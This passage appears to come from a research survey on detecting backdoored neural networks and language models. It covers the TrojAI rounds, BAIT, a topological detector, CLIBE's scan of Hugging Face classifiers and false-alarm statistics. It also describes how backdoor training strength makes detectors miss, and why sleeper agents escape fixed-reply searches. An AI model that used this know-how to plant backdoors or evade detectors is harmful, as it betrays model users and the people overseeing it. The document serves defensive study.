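### From vision to language models

Trigger inversion carried over to language surprisingly well, given that words, unlike pixels, cannot change in small steps. The best AUROC in each round ranged from 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four image rounds and from 0.92 to 0.95 in the five language rounds of 2021 and early 2022. But the teams had to rework their methods substantially for each new domain.

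In the first round on large language models, in April 2024, several detectors reached a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on a test set of only 12 models. If half of the models were backdoored, a random ranking would be perfect once in 924 tries, so the scores are unlikely to be luck. But six clean models would be far too few to measure a false-alarm rate.

One of these detectors, BAIT, searches for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. Training a model on a fixed reply makes each token of that reply strongly predict the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT appends each word in the vocabulary to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same sentence each time, with unusually high confidence. The backdoor can therefore be detected on clean inputs, but finding it requires searching the whole vocabulary. The method suits the models in that round, whose hidden replies were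 fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words, but a sleeper agent that writes insecure code has no fixed sentence to find.

Despite the perfect scores, the programme's own summary calls traditional detection for today's largest models "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This assessment refers to models much larger than those in the round and to subtler triggers, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, which the round did not test.

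### Results that did not transfer

The organisers tested generalisation by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detector did well on its own round and poorly on the others. Another team's detectors generalised more broadly with each successive round, so experience with varied models helped. Detectors tended to score better on the released training models than on the withheld ones.

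In a separate analysis, many detectors still worked when the architecture or dataset changed, but they were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training epochs, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors generalise across domains only to a limited extent and still need considerable retuning for new tasks.

"Natural Trojans" caused false alarms throughout the programme. These are shortcuts that a clean model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass. An input that exploits the shortcut can change the output much as a planted trigger would. Training the detector on more clean data would not remove these false alarms, because the weakness is real.

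### The topological detector of 2021

An early detector tested on TrojAI models came closer to a global representation statistic, because it started from activations. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, fed many images to a network and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each one. They then applied persistent homology, the method used on the password-locked models, with neurons as the points. The distance between neurons $i$ and $j$ was

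$$w_{ij} = 1 - \rho_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between their responses, so neurons that respond together lie close together.

Zheng and colleagues compared 70 clean and 70 backdoored networks that recognise handwritten digits. In the backdoored networks, separate groups of neurons merged at smaller distances, and the most persistent loop persisted over a wider range of distances. That loop often included a strong link between an early layer and a late one. They interpret this link as a shortcut from recognising the trigger to making the prediction.

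This first comparison used the poisoned training data, including the triggers. To make the detector realistic, the researchers replaced those data with a few clean images, changing one pixel or small patch at a time. The difference between clean and backdoored networks remained. They then summarised each network in 12 topological numbers and trained a small classifier on networks already labelled clean or backdoored. Its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.97 on models they had built. It was 0.87 and 0.69 on two architectures from TrojAI's first round.

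Training a classifier to detect backdoored models assumes that the defender can obtain models similar to the suspect, some known to be clean and others backdoored in roughly the way the attacker would choose. Zheng and colleagues met this condition by using the same trigger shape in all their own backdoored models. For a large language model, a defender would have to fine-tune dozens of copies with guessed backdoors, and the classifier might still miss a kind of backdoor not included in its training.

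### Stronger and weaker backdoor training

An attacker can break that assumption with an existing attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied only how intensively they trained the backdoor into RoBERTa, a small language model they used to classify sentiment and hate speech.

| Training | Poisoned share of data | Learning rate | Stopping point |
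|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | Attack success of 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | Attack success of 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 200 epochs |

One study tested two trigger-inversion methods, PICCOLO and DBS, and a classifier that uses simple statistics of each layer's weights. On a standard set of 140 TrojAI models, the three detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models. Conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On the hate-speech data, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

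The detectors failed for different reasons. Conservative training stops before the model fits the poisoned examples closely, so even the true trigger has a high loss and PICCOLO may not flag it. Aggressive training ties the backdoor so tightly to the exact trigger that gradients at nearby inputs barely help the search find it. It also moves the weights much further than usual, and the weight classifier missed these models because they lay outside the range of its training examples. A simple alarm on distance from a trusted parent would be less likely to miss a model because its weights had changed more.

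Later results from TrojAI partly support the finding. In the question-answering round, backdoors had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of attack success. Reese and colleagues tested the submitted detectors on weaker backdoors, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. For the language-model round, they used 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. The four detectors that had earlier scored perfectly varied widely on these models, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing. Weak backdoors are therefore not always harder to detect, but a benchmark that includes only strong ones can miss serious detector failures.

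### Screening public models

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches for backdoors in text classifiers without needing labelled backdoored models. It targets backdoors whose trigger is a general quality of the text, such as a poetic style, a rare sentence structure or a machine-written continuation.

CLIBE makes a small change to the weights of one layer so that the classifier assigns a chosen wrong label to as many as 80 reference texts. It then runs the altered classifier on other reference texts. In a backdoored model, the change tends to activate neurons that serve the backdoor, so the other texts also get the wrong label, all with similar confidence. CLIBE measures this similarity with the entropy of the margin between the wrong and the right label across texts, and flags a model if the entropy is below 2.0. Unlike the two layerwise entropies, this entropy describes the spread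 of one score over many texts.

In the main laboratory tests, CLIBE detected 75% to 100% of backdoored models, with false-alarm rates of 0% to 10%. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the weight change and measured the same entropy on the original BERT-based news classifiers, they detected only 3% to 8% of backdoored models, about the same as the false-alarm rate. This is some of the most direct evidence that a summary of a model's ordinary behaviour on clean text can miss a backdoor that becomes visible when the defender changes the model's weights.

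CLIBE flagged three of 49 popular classifiers from Hugging Face, a public model hub. The average false-alarm rate in the main laboratory tests was about 3.4%, which would give 1.7 alarms from 49 clean models, so three flags alone are weak evidence of backdoors. Stronger evidence came from testing the flagged models with the three kinds of trigger text. Two of the models made few mistakes, but the third, a toxicity classifier with over 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of the texts with machine-written continuations.

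Zeng and colleagues hypothesize that someone planted a backdoor in the classifier. The classifier could also have a natural weakness with the same effect, having learned to overlook insults in certain kinds of long text. Testing clean toxicity classifiers on the same texts would help distinguish the two explanations, though users would have reason to avoid the model either way.

### False alarms when backdoors are rare

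A clean record on a small sample allows for a high false-alarm rate. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarm among $n$ independent clean models is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a detector raises no false alarms on 50 clean models, the number in the revised study of LoRA adapters by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate is 5.8%. With four clean models, as in Lelle's main experiment, the limit is 53%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. The largest TrojAI test set had 504 models, about half of them clean.

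These rates matter because backdoors are presumably much rarer on a public hub than in a benchmark. If a share $\pi$ of models is backdoored and the detector catches a share $r$ of those, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table assumes a detector that catches every backdoored model.

| Share of models backdoored | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
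|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 50% |

If one model in a collection of 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce about 50 false alarms and at most one correct one. The same detector would look excellent in a TrojAI round. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common backdoors are.

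### Ranking models for closer inspection

An alarm can be useful even if only 2% of the models it flags are backdoored, since a flagged model is still about 20 times as likely to have a backdoor as it was before the alarm. Suppose a hub can thoroughly inspect only 50 of every 1,000 uploads. Choosing them at random would catch 5% of the backdoored models. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with equal spread, inspecting the 50 models ranked highest by a statistic with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch about 75%. With an AUROC of 0.65, close to what Lelle's statistics achieved on the 7-billion-parameter model, it would catch about 14%.

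Screening models with weight statistics before running slower tests is worthwhile because the statistics are quick to compute. In TrojAI, computing and classifying them took about 50 minutes for an entire question-answering round, while CLIBE needs more than six minutes for a single small classifier. As future work, Reese and colleagues mention screening models with weight analysis and then verifying the suspicious ones with trigger inversion.

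### What a trusted checkpoint makes possible

A laboratory that trains its own models can not only rank them but also subtract a trusted earlier checkpoint and train matched controls from it on vetted data. It can also use the intermediate checkpoints to find the step at which a run departed from its controls, then examine the data used there. The controls are essential because Wang's monitor raised false alarms even on healthy runs.

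Checking fewer models also produces fewer false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a laboratory that checks 20 models a year would investigate about one false alarm. The same rate would produce about 40,000 across Hugging Face, which had more than 800,000 models when Zeng and colleagues wrote. But the laboratory loses its advantage if the person who planted the backdoor also prepared the trusted checkpoint or the controls.

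A public hub usually does not know how an uploader trained a model, and it cannot train matched controls for every model. But it has many fine-tunes of the same popular base models, which could show the usual range of a statistic, although nobody has certified them all as clean. The hub could also ask uploaders to name the parent checkpoint, then check the claim by comparing the two sets of weights. If the parent is public, the hub could then measure the update, meaning the change from the parent's weights, instead of the finished weights.
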